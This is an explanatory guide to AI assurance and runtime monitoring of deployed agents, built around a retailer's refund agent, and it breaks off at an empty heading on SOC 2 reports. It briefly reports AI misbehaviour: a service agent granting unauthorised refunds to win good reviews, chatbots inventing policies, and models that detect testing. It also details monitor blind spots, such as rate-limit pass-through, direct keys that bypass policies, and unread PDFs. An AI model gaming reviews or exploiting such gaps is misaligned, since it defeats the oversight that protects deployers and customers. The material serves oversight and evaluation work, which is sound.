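# AI assurance and operational oversight services for live deployments: what they monitor and who verifies them

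## What assurance services offer and who can check them

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, so that others know how far to rely on it. A deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, can do part of this work itself. It can also buy monitoring, testing, auditing or certification from outside companies called assurance firms. The industry is young, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated the British market at about £1 billion in 2024.

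A customer-service agent that can issue refunds is the sort of system that needs assurance services. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software as well as answering questions. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). A retailer connects such an agent to its order records, payment system and written refund policy. The agent reads a customer's message, finds the order, checks whether the policy allows a refund and, if it does, sends the money.

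Mistakes in customer service can look like good service. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* relays a case from CNBC in which a service agent granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. Courts, regulators and insurers have been making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

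### Why a test before launch goes out of date

A careful retailer tests the agent before customers use it, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains why that is not enough. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. The same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

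Even an accurate test shows only how the agent behaved at the time. Customers later learn which stories win a refund, and they complain about different things in December than in June. The data change with each new product and each edit to the refund policy. An engineer may connect a new tool, such as a loyalty-points system, and the agent can then give away points, which nobody tested. The supplier of the underlying model can also change it without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores the instruction. No error message appears, and weeks pass before anyone connects the problem with falling satisfaction scores.

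How quickly does a test result age? Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, tried to measure this for an agent that conducts live job interviews, using 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 that human reviewers had scored. They treat the agent's reliability in week t as a hidden quantity θ that moves for two reasons:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t) + η(t)

Here g is the effect of deliberate repairs, and η covers every change the firm's records do not explain, with a variance of q per week. If an evaluation leaves a variance of P around the estimate of θ, that variance grows to P + qs after s weeks. The evaluation stops being informative once the total reaches D², where D is the size of change the firm cares about, so its useful life is s = (D² − P)/q. Zhang and Esposito set D to the largest shift they saw across a logged software update and got a useful life of about five weeks.

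That figure is imprecise because it comes from a single agent and depends on a few sudden jumps. The study gives stronger evidence that reliability changed materially between the updates in the firm's log. Keeping the same model name doesn't prevent such changes, because a vendor can change what it serves under that name. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which the agent's adjusted score rose over the whole period. A firm that switches to a stricter reviewer can therefore easily mistake the lower scores for a sign that the agent is failing.

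### Visibility, control and confidence

A deployer in this position can buy visibility, control or confidence.

Visibility means knowing which AI systems the organisation runs and what they are doing, and it starts with an inventory. Sharma (2026), in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, maintains that few large companies could count the AI agents with access to their financial systems, though Sharma is a managing partner at EY, which sells services in this area. Participants in NIST's workshops worried that employers cannot see which AI services their staff use on personal devices. After the inventory, the organisation adds logs of each message, lookup and payment, then measures of performance, then alerts for when a measure leaves its normal range. Runtime monitoring means observing a system's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in use, partly to detect drift, a change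 over time in the data the system receives or in how well it performs.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure gives steady service
- human factors: whether people get clear, high-quality output from it
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and standards
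- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

A product that covers one of these may miss problems in the others. Software that tracks error rates and response times would not flag a refund agent that responds quickly and never crashes but gives far too much money back. To catch such problems, *AI Assurance* recommends scoring the quality of answers continuously and flagging a decline past a set threshold.

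Control is the means to limit or stop the system. For the refund agent, this might be a cap on each refund, a rule that a person must approve anything larger, and a switch that shuts the agent off. It might also include a guardrail, which is software that checks an input, output or action during use and can block, change or hold it.

Assurance services offer confidence to people who will never see a system's logs, through reports, certificates and insurance. Demand for this seems to be growing. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, describes investors who require assurance evidence before they invest, insurers who consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams that are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual duty.

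Buying one of these services does not supply the others. A dashboard can show refunds doubling overnight while nobody on duty has the authority to pause the agent. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring turned up an anomaly. In Zhang and Esposito's model, an evaluation is worth nothing if repairs cannot respond to what it finds, and the firm loses the money it spent on it. Controls also need monitoring. A cap of £50 stops one large theft but allows ten thousand mistaken refunds of £40, which nobody may notice if refunds aren't monitored. A certificate for the retailer's management procedures does not block payments, and insurance pays only after the loss. Even if a retailer's private monitoring is excellent, its customers and regulators have only its word for that.

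### Who does the checking

How far a check can be trusted depends on the checker's interest in the result. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes three types of check. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own system, such as when the retailer's staff read a sample of the agent's conversations. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the system, such as when the retailer inspects the agent's supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the system.

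Under the ISO/IEC definitions, even an outside consultant does first-party work when acting for the retailer and under its control. By the same reasoning, a monitoring platform that the retailer rents and configures for itself is also first-party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. Taken literally, that could include colleagues from another department.

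The words "audit" and "assurance" are used even more loosely. Kim and colleagues, who have tried out an assurance framework on two systems, distinguish them along three dimensions, borrowing from business accounting. In their sense, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive, establishing where the system breaks the rules. Assurance, of which auditing is a large part, also examines the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement.

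Sources use "audit" and "assurance" differently, so a buyer learns little from either word in a brochure and has to find out what the assessor actually did. Kim and colleagues use "assurance" for much of what, they acknowledge, earlier researchers called "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the largest developers, also uses "audit" in this way, for an examination that covers a company's practices as well as its systems and continues through development and deployment. ISO/IEC defines an audit as an objective evaluation of anything against requirements set beforehand. *AI Assurance* uses its title phrase for software testing, while *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, extends "assurance" to organisations and professionals.

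The names for the results are more settled. An attestation, as accountants use the term, is a signed report in which an independent practitioner gives an opinion on an organisation's claims or controls. A SOC 2 report, which covers a supplier's security controls, is an example. ISO/IEC uses "attestation" more broadly, for any statement that something has met its requirements. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a system or organisation meets a written standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or testing body is itself competent and impartial, so it applies to the certifier and not to the retailer. ISO/IEC notes that a statement that requirements have been met does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

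### The chain of verification

Accreditation exists because a buyer who cannot judge an AI system usually cannot judge its assessor either. An accreditation body therefore checks the assessor, who checks the system.

Checking starts with the deployer, here the retailer, which can inspect the most. It has every conversation, refund and complaint, along with the agent's settings. It can also impose the fastest sanctions by lowering the refund cap, switching the agent off or dropping the supplier. It usually cannot inspect the underlying model, which belongs to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too.

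The assurance firm comes next. Its view depends on the contract and on the client's cooperation. The UK government lists what an assessor may need:

- the stated limits of the system's use
- its training data and its outputs
- its algorithm and parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring and repair
- the documents that describe its governance

Some assessors get full access to a system's inner workings, while others get only paperwork. Clients withhold some material to protect commercial secrets and cannot supply other material because they never recorded it in a usable form. The assurance firm's sanctions are to give a critical opinion, refuse a certificate, or suspend or withdraw one it has issued. It cannot order the retailer to turn off the agent unless the retailer has agreed to that by contract.

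An accreditor or a professional reviewer checks the assurance firm. UKAS, the British national accreditation service, assesses whether certifiers are competent, impartial and consistent, and it uses ISO/IEC 17021-1 to assess certifiers of AI management systems. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another firm periodically inspects their work under a professional body's rules. Both kinds of reviewer study the assessor's methods and a sample of its files, but they do not repeat the examination of the refund agent. An accreditor can suspend or withdraw its recognition, and a bad peer review can damage a firm's standing and lead its professional body to discipline it.

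Many assurance firms have nobody overseeing them. One participant in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. In 2025, the UK government found that none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

A public authority, such as a regulator or a court, is at the top of the chain. Where the law gives it the power, it can demand documents from everyone below it, impose fines, award damages or forbid the use of a system. These are the heaviest sanctions, but they often come only after a complaint or an injury. If no law covers the system, the chain ends with private bodies.

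Each party in the chain has less direct knowledge of the agent than the one before. The retailer sees refunds, the certifier sees the retailer's records of how it handles refunds, and the accreditor sees the certifier's file on the retailer. If the retailer omits something from its records, the certifier and accreditor can both miss it, even if no one has lied.

### The client-pays model

Under the client-pays model, the deployer being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. This is practical because the deployer wants the certificate, and the same contract can give the assessor access to the logs. But an assessor who finds too many faults risks losing income, because the deployer can switch to a more lenient rival the next year. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A certifier with its own owners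 and offices is independent but may still have a reason to please its client. Having someone else pay changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. An insurer that pays for an assessment, for example, has good reason to look for faults, but mainly those that lead to claims.

Independence is also just one of four conditions, and an assessment must meet all four. Competence is hard to establish in such a new field. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers whether assurance should become a profession, with the training, certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies that established professions have. In Britain, the computing institute BCS now leads that work within a government-backed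 consortium, according to techUK.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies know their own systems well but have a conflict of interest when they vouch for them, while independent outsiders often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

Scope is the range of systems, versions, uses, risks and dates that an assessment covers. If an expert, independent assessor with full access examined the March version of the refund agent in English for data leaks, the findings are no evidence about whether the December version overpays customers who write in Spanish. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says the scope of New York City's law on audits of hiring tools appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

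A buyer comparing services for the refund agent would want to know whether each one monitors the conversations and payments or only the error counts, and whether it checks every refund as it happens or a sample once a year. The buyer would also want to know whether the person who receives an alert at three in the morning can stop the agent or only send an email, who chose the assessor, who pays, and who would find out if the assessor did the job badly.

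## Monitoring a live AI agent with a commercial platform

A commercial monitoring platform records what a live AI system does, scores the records and, if the customer chooses, blocks some of the system's actions. Datadog, an American company that began by monitoring servers and ordinary software, sells one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell others alongside their cloud services. The companies' documentation is detailed enough to show how a retailer could monitor a refund agent, but it covers the platforms' features far more fully than their accuracy.

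### Finding agents and recording what they do

The retailer first has to find its agents, including any staff set up without telling the IT department. In May, Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, a registry and control panel for AI agents, at $15 per user per month. One preview feature imports agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds, and another searches employees' Windows computers for unregistered agents. At launch, that search detected only OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's machine, but Microsoft promised to add others such as Claude Code. Datadog's *Set Up AI Guard* describes a similar list, which marks the agents that Datadog's guardrail already protects. Engineers have to connect each agent separately.

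Once they connect the refund agent, every customer request leaves a trace, a full record from arrival to reply. A trace consists of spans, each recording a single step. One trace might contain the customer's message, the order lookup, the policy text the agent consulted, a payment call for £38 and the reply. Dashboards then aggregate the traces. Datadog's *Investigate* lists request volume, response times, errors, the amount of text processed and which models the agent called, none of which shows whether the retailer owed the customer £38.

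### Scoring the conversations

The simplest way to score a trace is a rule in ordinary code. Datadog's *Evaluations* recommends code for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a tool returned nothing. A retailer could use code to compare each payment with the price on the order. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can handle wording that no rule covers. The most flexible option is a model judge, a large language model that reads the trace and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent applied the 30-day return limit correctly.

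AWS offers 13 ready-made model judges that score a sample of live traces (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*, 2026). Customers cannot change the models or instructions inside them (AWS, *Built-in evaluators*), so a retailer that wants its refund policy included in a judge's instructions has to write its own judge.

Datadog's *AI Guard* describes a guardrail in which a fast classifier screens the conversation before the agent acts and passes anything suspicious to a large language model for a closer look. The check usually takes less than a tenth of a second. It looks for eleven kinds of attack or abuse, including customers who claim false authority and documents that contain hidden instructions. If the agent misreads the policy and refunds a coat after 60 days, that mistake fits none of the eleven, so the retailer would need a separate quality check to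 find it.

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the platform reacts. An earlier version of *Get Started with AI Guard*, Datadog's documentation for its guardrail, described a threshold from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The right setting depends on how much missed attacks and false alarms would each harm the retailer, which the seller cannot know. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that returns only the scores and leaves the customer to decide whether to block, pass, retry or log.

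The platform can alert staff when results match a pattern, such as several refusals from one agent in a short time. It can also queue conversations for people to read. Hoover and Potts, in *Annotate traces to improve LLM quality with Datadog Agent Observability*, give examples of routing rules: a low score, a thumbs-down from the customer, or a random 10% of matching traces. A random sample of all traffic is the best guide to how the agent is doing, because the other rules select only conversations with a low score or a thumbs-down. Those rules can miss errors in the customer's favour, such as a £40 overpayment, because the customer is unlikely to press thumbs-down.

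### Which settings can stop a refund

Everything described so far observes the agent, except possibly the guardrail, which blocks requests only if the customer turns blocking on. By default, AI Guard reports that it would have denied a request but lets it proceed. AWS and Lakera, an AI security company, also offer an observe-only mode. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* advises customers to start in that mode and review the detections in their own traffic before enabling enforcement.

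| Product | Observes only | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog: AI Guard | Monitor only (default) | Block unsafe |
| AWS: Policy in AgentCore | Log only | Enforce |
| Lakera: Agent Behavior Defense | Detect | Enforce |

AWS's Policy product checks tool calls against fixed rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may use a refund tool, and only for refunds up to $500. The software denies any action that no rule permits. Unlike a model, a fixed rule always produces the same result for the same request, and wording in the conversation cannot change the number it compares.

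Fixed rules still need testing. AWS's example states that refunds must be "$500 or less", but the printed code permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule also can't determine whether a customer who asks for £40 deserves it.

Blocking an agent may not stop it completely. Microsoft notes that blocking an agent built in SharePoint or in Foundry, its platform for developers, affects only whether the agent is available in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A refund agent built in Foundry that serves customers through the retailer's website could therefore keep issuing refunds after it is blocked.

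Guardrails can also stop checking while the agent keeps running. AI Guard accepts 700 requests a minute from each organisation unless the customer arranges a higher limit. Above that, Datadog's ready-made integrations let model calls and tool calls proceed unchecked. A retailer with 100,000 conversations a day averages about 69 a minute. If each one needs ten checks, the retailer is close to the limit on average and would exceed it at busy times. Strands Agents' *Datadog AI Guard*, from the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes the same behaviour when the guard service is unreachable. Some retailers would accept this, since the alternative is to refuse refunds during an outage. Engineers who write their own connection can choose to stop the agent instead.

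### What the platform cannot see

A registry of company agents does not cover the AI services that staff use on personal devices. A search of Windows computers misses agents on other devices and any agent it doesn't yet recognise.

Even a registered agent can act outside the platform's connections. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the product intercepts traffic through AWS's gateway. If an engineer gives the refund agent a direct key to the payment system, the $500 limit no longer applies to payments made with that key. AI Guard reads text and images but does not open PDF files, so it cannot check a customer's PDF receipt unless the retailer extracts the text first.

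The record can also have gaps, because Datadog's tracing system keeps only a sample of spans by default and may discard the record of a check that took place. To keep every span, the retailer has to create a filter set to 100% and place it above any other filter that matches the same spans.

The platform can also miss unannounced changes to the underlying model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tried to detect such changes from outside by sending the same short query every hour to models offered online and comparing the probabilities they gave to possible next words. It reported a change only when the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, but still found 37 suspected changes across 29 services and 7 suppliers. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to stay the same. Two suppliers replied that they could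 not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

This test costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it needs access to the model's probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by using prompts on which a tiny change in the model visibly alters the output. Either test could detect that the retailer's model has changed, but not whether its refund decisions got worse. Openlayer, which sells AI testing and monitoring, says it catches unannounced updates by comparing live scores with scores from before launch. Its *Third-Party AI Risk Management and Vendor Governance (July 2026)* (2026) gives no figures for how many updates it catches or how quickly.

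Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the payment fails. The customer leaves satisfied, then disputes the charge with the bank a month later. Datadog lets customers attach later feedback to an earlier trace, so the retailer could link the dispute to the conversation. But Datadog keeps indexed traces for only 15 days by default, so the retailer would first have to extend that period and connect its payment records.

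### How many alerts are right

When harms are rare, most alerts are false, even with a good detector. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. If its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it would raise 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones each day.

- True alerts: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alerts: 2% of 99,900 = 1,998
- Share of alerts that are right: 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

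The detector also misses five harmful conversations. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, the day's 2,093 alerts take about 70 hours, or nearly nine people working eight-hour shifts. If the retailer blocks every flagged conversation instead, it turns away 1,998 harmless customers a day to stop 95 harmful requests.

Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 4.8% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share to about 32%. If the rate stayed at 2%, adding a second check with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would raise the share to 69%, because about 90 true alerts and 40 false ones would pass both checks. But the mistakes are probably related, since different models are likely to misclassify the same conversations.

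### Hiring people to review

A retailer that can't spare nine reviewers can pay an outside company to do some of the work. CloudFactory's *When the cost of AI errors is too high to risk* advertises a managed service that validates, corrects and scores a model's outputs in near real time. Bridewell's *Continuous AI Governance & Assurance as a Service* offers periodic reviews of risks, compliance and controls, using Microsoft's data-protection software. Bridewell's reviews might reveal that nobody has tested the refund cap since spring, while a reviewer of outputs is more likely to find an individual refund that was too large. Microsoft's partners also offer to run Agent 365 for customers.

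A buyer should ask a monitoring company how many errors its reviewers miss and what they are allowed to do when they find one. CloudFactory does not specify how much of its checking is done by people, or give an error rate. Bridewell reports its findings to the client and discusses them, but this advice does not stop a payment unless the client acts on it.

Human reviewers miss errors too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), who work for the company that runs the agent, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two annotators read the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated scores. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those one annotator had missed a real defect. A retailer can estimate its reviewers' error rate by having two of them read some of the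 same conversations, though this costs more.

### How long it takes to notice that the agent is worse

Alerts concern single conversations, but the retailer also wants to know whether the agent's overall error rate has risen. Suppose reviewers find errors in 2% of cases in a normal month and the rate then rises to 3%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of checked cases needed in each period is roughly:

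n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 limits false alarms and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. A team that checks 200 conversations a day needs 19 days to collect one period's cases, and the agent makes 1,000 extra mistakes on each of those days. Rarer problems need far larger samples. If harmful conversations rose from 100 to 150 in every 100,000, the same formula would require about 78,000 checked cases in each period. People cannot read that many, so retailers use automated scores despite their errors.

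Running the test every day also makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5% chance of one, so with fresh data each day the chance of at least one in two weeks is about 51%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured a similar effect on two public datasets of scored text. A rolling test of the kind it calls the industry default raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. A method designed for continuous checking kept the rate to about 3% and still detected most of the changes.

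*Who Drifted* also addresses the possibility that the judge has changed instead of the agent, and sets aside a separate stream of observations to test the judge alone. For the refund agent, the retailer could keep a few hundred old conversations with agreed answers and have the judge score them again each week. If those scores fall, the judge has probably changed. The old conversations cannot reveal a change in the agent, so the retailer also needs new ones.

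A drift detector that rarely raises false alarms may also rarely detect drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several detectors on simulated 30-day periods, some with drift and some without. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, had few false alarms and detected drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. Maximum mean discrepancy had very few false alarms but detected almost nothing at its default settings. The study used tabular data with artificial changes, so its rates may not apply to conversations. A retailer can run a similar check by altering some of its own data and seeing whether the detector flags the change.

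Labels from a second model can slightly shorten the delay before an alarm. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the true error rate of a question-answering model passed the allowed level at step 280. The method raised its alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for an alternative.

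### Independent tests of guardrails and judges

The alert example may assume error rates that are too low. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on safe and unsafe prompts, written reasoning and final answers. Some models blocked large amounts of safe content, while others let much of the unsafe content through. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, the retailer would catch 90 harmful conversations a day and get about 9,100 false alerts, so only about one alert in a hundred would be correct. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a benchmark of unsafe content has little to do with overpaid refunds. The models also varied in how well they resisted deliberate attempts to bypass them.

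For an agent that can act, the alert also has to come in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 9,429 records of coding agents, some of which began doing something harmful, such as sending out private data, at a marked step. It counts a detection as early if it came at the harmful step or within the next three. A guardrail with 847 fixed patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of its detections were early, about what random timing would give. More than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so it had reacted to harmless code.

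Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuitable for real-time oversight is too broad for the refund agent, because enforcing a limit on payment size means checking a number, not guessing at intent. The records are also tidier than real logs; language models wrote them to match real incidents. A refund agent leaves less time than *StepShield* allows, because one tool call sends the money and an alert one step later is too late to prevent the payment.

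Zhang and colleagues' food-ordering agent is closer to the refund agent because it handles a basket, a confirmation step and an order over several messages. A model judge scored each test conversation, and an automated gate was supposed to flag failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found.

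These numbers understate how many problems the model judge noticed. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the basket or the confirmation step. But the judge could score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate, which engineers had set to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed one of a few fixed checks.

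The result of zero out of 23 therefore measures the whole system and provides little evidence about the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues expect that adding the missing categories would fix the labels, but that the judge would also need data on how the basket changed between messages to catch many of the remaining defects. They have not tested either repair. Their evidence comes from one agent, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so other systems may do better. They relied on a single analyst for the 23 defects. A retailer can check for the same fault by planting a conversation that should fail and following it from the judge's score to the person who receives the alert.

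*OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks of varying difficulty, shows how headline scores can mislead. It found 143 cases in which a model judge gave credit that the record did not support, often because the judge mistook a plausible description of an action for the action itself. With a refund agent, such a judge would accept the sentence "I have issued your refund" when no payment took place. A code rule that checks for the payment avoids this mistake and costs almost nothing to run.

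*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge with its own automated check of whether an agent's answers had support in its tool records. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but both rejected most answers. The judge accepted only 6.4% and the automated check 20.9%. Two checkers giving random verdicts at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Buyers therefore learn very little from an advertised "78% agreement" unless the seller also reports kappa.

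### Correcting for a monitor's errors

If the retailer knows its detector's error rates, it can try to work back from the number of alerts to the true number of harmful conversations. Zhang and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from medical screening:

true rate = (alert rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. In the alert example, the alert rate is 2.093%, the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity is 98%. With these values, the formula gives the correct share of harmful cases, 0.1%.

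But the estimate depends heavily on the monitor's specificity. If the retailer assumes 98.1% when the true figure is 98%, the formula gives about 207 harmful conversations a day, twice the real number. If it assumes 97.9%, the result is slightly below zero. An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore makes the estimate useless. If the monitor raises no alerts, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100, no correction can recover the true rate.

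The retailer also can't use the error rates from someone else's test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the kind of conversations it evaluates, so in general they do not carry over from one agent to another. The paper recommends that people check a random sample drawn with known probabilities. Its method has not yet been tested with live model judges, but random sampling is an old and sound practice.

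### Who verifies the monitor

Platform sellers publish little about their products' accuracy. Datadog lists 13 languages in which it has verified its guardrail's detection, but doesn't give the share of attacks the guardrail catches or the share of harmless requests it flags. Lakera says one of its detectors, still in beta, favours few false alarms over catching every marginal case, but gives no figures either.

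The retailer can run an acceptance test before relying on the product. Hoover and Potts, who write for Datadog, suggest that 100 to 200 human-labelled conversations are often enough to improve a model judge. That may be true for common faults, but if one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of containing any. The retailer would therefore have to write harmful examples and add them to the test. If the detector caught 95 of 100, its true detection rate on such examples could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and real customers will think of tricks that the retailer's staff did not. The false-flag rate is easier to measure because nearly every ordinary conversation is harmless.

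An acceptance test goes out of date as well. Datadog manages the models inside AI Guard and adds new categories of attack, so the retailer should repeat the test on a schedule and whenever it changes its own agent. Academic results go out of date for the same reason, and researchers often use generated data to test open models instead of the product a retailer would buy.

Some guardrails may have no public tests. Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools, keeps a catalogue of guardrails with space for test results, but its entry for Amazon's *Bedrock Guardrails* lists none.

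Many sellers advertise rankings by industry analysts instead. Openlayer cites its appearance in a market guide from the research firm Gartner. Credo AI, whose governance platform now includes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, cites its place as a "Leader" in a report by Forrester, a rival research firm. Analysts compare features, strategy and customers' opinions, which can help a buyer draw up a shortlist. They do not usually run every product on the same labelled conversations and count the errors, so a high ranking is not evidence that a detector catches, say, 95% of harmful refunds or wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones.

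A signed log provides stronger evidence, but only about whether records have been changed since they were written. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each record and the previous record's hash, then signs the result with a secret key. If an employee later changes a refund from £380 to £38, the hashes no longer match. Someone who holds the key could rebuild the whole chain, so it helps if an outside party keeps a copy of the latest hash. Such a log is useful in disputes and to companies legally required to keep records.

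The signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since the software signed it. If the monitor wrongly approved a refund, the log keeps a record of that approval. An intact log can also omit a payment that the agent made through a connection the platform didn't monitor. A signed log of the food-ordering agent's 100 conversations would have proved that the gate passed all of them, including those with the 23 defects.

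## SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

A retailer can test a guardrail on its own conversations, but it can't inspect the offices and servers of the company that supplies its refund agent. The supplier holds customers' names, addresses and orders, and its engineers may be able to change how the agent works. Business customers in the United States often ask such a supplier for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports, which date from 2011.

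### What the accountant examines

A control is a measure that limits a risk, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve each change to the refund agent's instructions. The supplier's managers describe their system, list its controls and sign a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant then looks for evidence that the controls exist and work, for example by checking who approved a sample of recent changes.

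The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), a podcast from the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki explains that one examination can cover a single category or several. A report on security alone is therefore no evidence that the agent calculates refunds correctly.

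The supplier and the accountant each write part of the report:

| Part of the report | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Accountant |
| Statement that the description is accurate | Supplier |
| Description of the system | Supplier |
| List of controls | Supplier |
| Tests of the controls, with results | Accountant |
| Other information (optional) | Supplier |

In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. A Type 1 report could confirm that on 1 March the supplier had a rule requiring a second engineer's approval. The retailer would need a Type 2 report to learn whether the engineers followed that rule from then until August.

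Even a Type 2 report relies on samples. Suppose 10% of the changes to the agent had no second approval, and the accountant checks 25 changes at random. The chance that all 25 had a second approval is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. An accountant can also give a favourable overall opinion while listing individual controls that failed, so the retailer has to read the test results as well as the opinion.

Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, although many suppliers advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The attestation offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and state laws require a licensed accountant to perform it. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, who cannot switch the agent off.

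The report's scope can also be narrower than a buyer expects. The description may exclude the supplier's own suppliers, including the developer of the model inside the agent. Its conclusions may depend on the retailer doing certain things itself, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

### What the criteria miss in an AI agent

An accountant can use the AICPA's criteria to examine who has access to the refund agent's settings, whether the supplier encrypts customers' data and whether staff respond to security incidents. These checks are useful because a thief who gets into the settings could raise the refund cap. But the AICPA did not write the criteria to test how an AI model behaves. The current version dates from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022, according to the security company Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

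Processing integrity is the category closest to the agent's decisions. Suppose the supplier's control is that an employee reviews 50 refunds every Friday. The accountant would look for records that the reviews took place and that someone followed up on the errors. If the employee misunderstood the return policy and approved the same wrong decision every week, the records could still look complete. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the refunds with the policy.

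### Warnings about "fast and easy" reports

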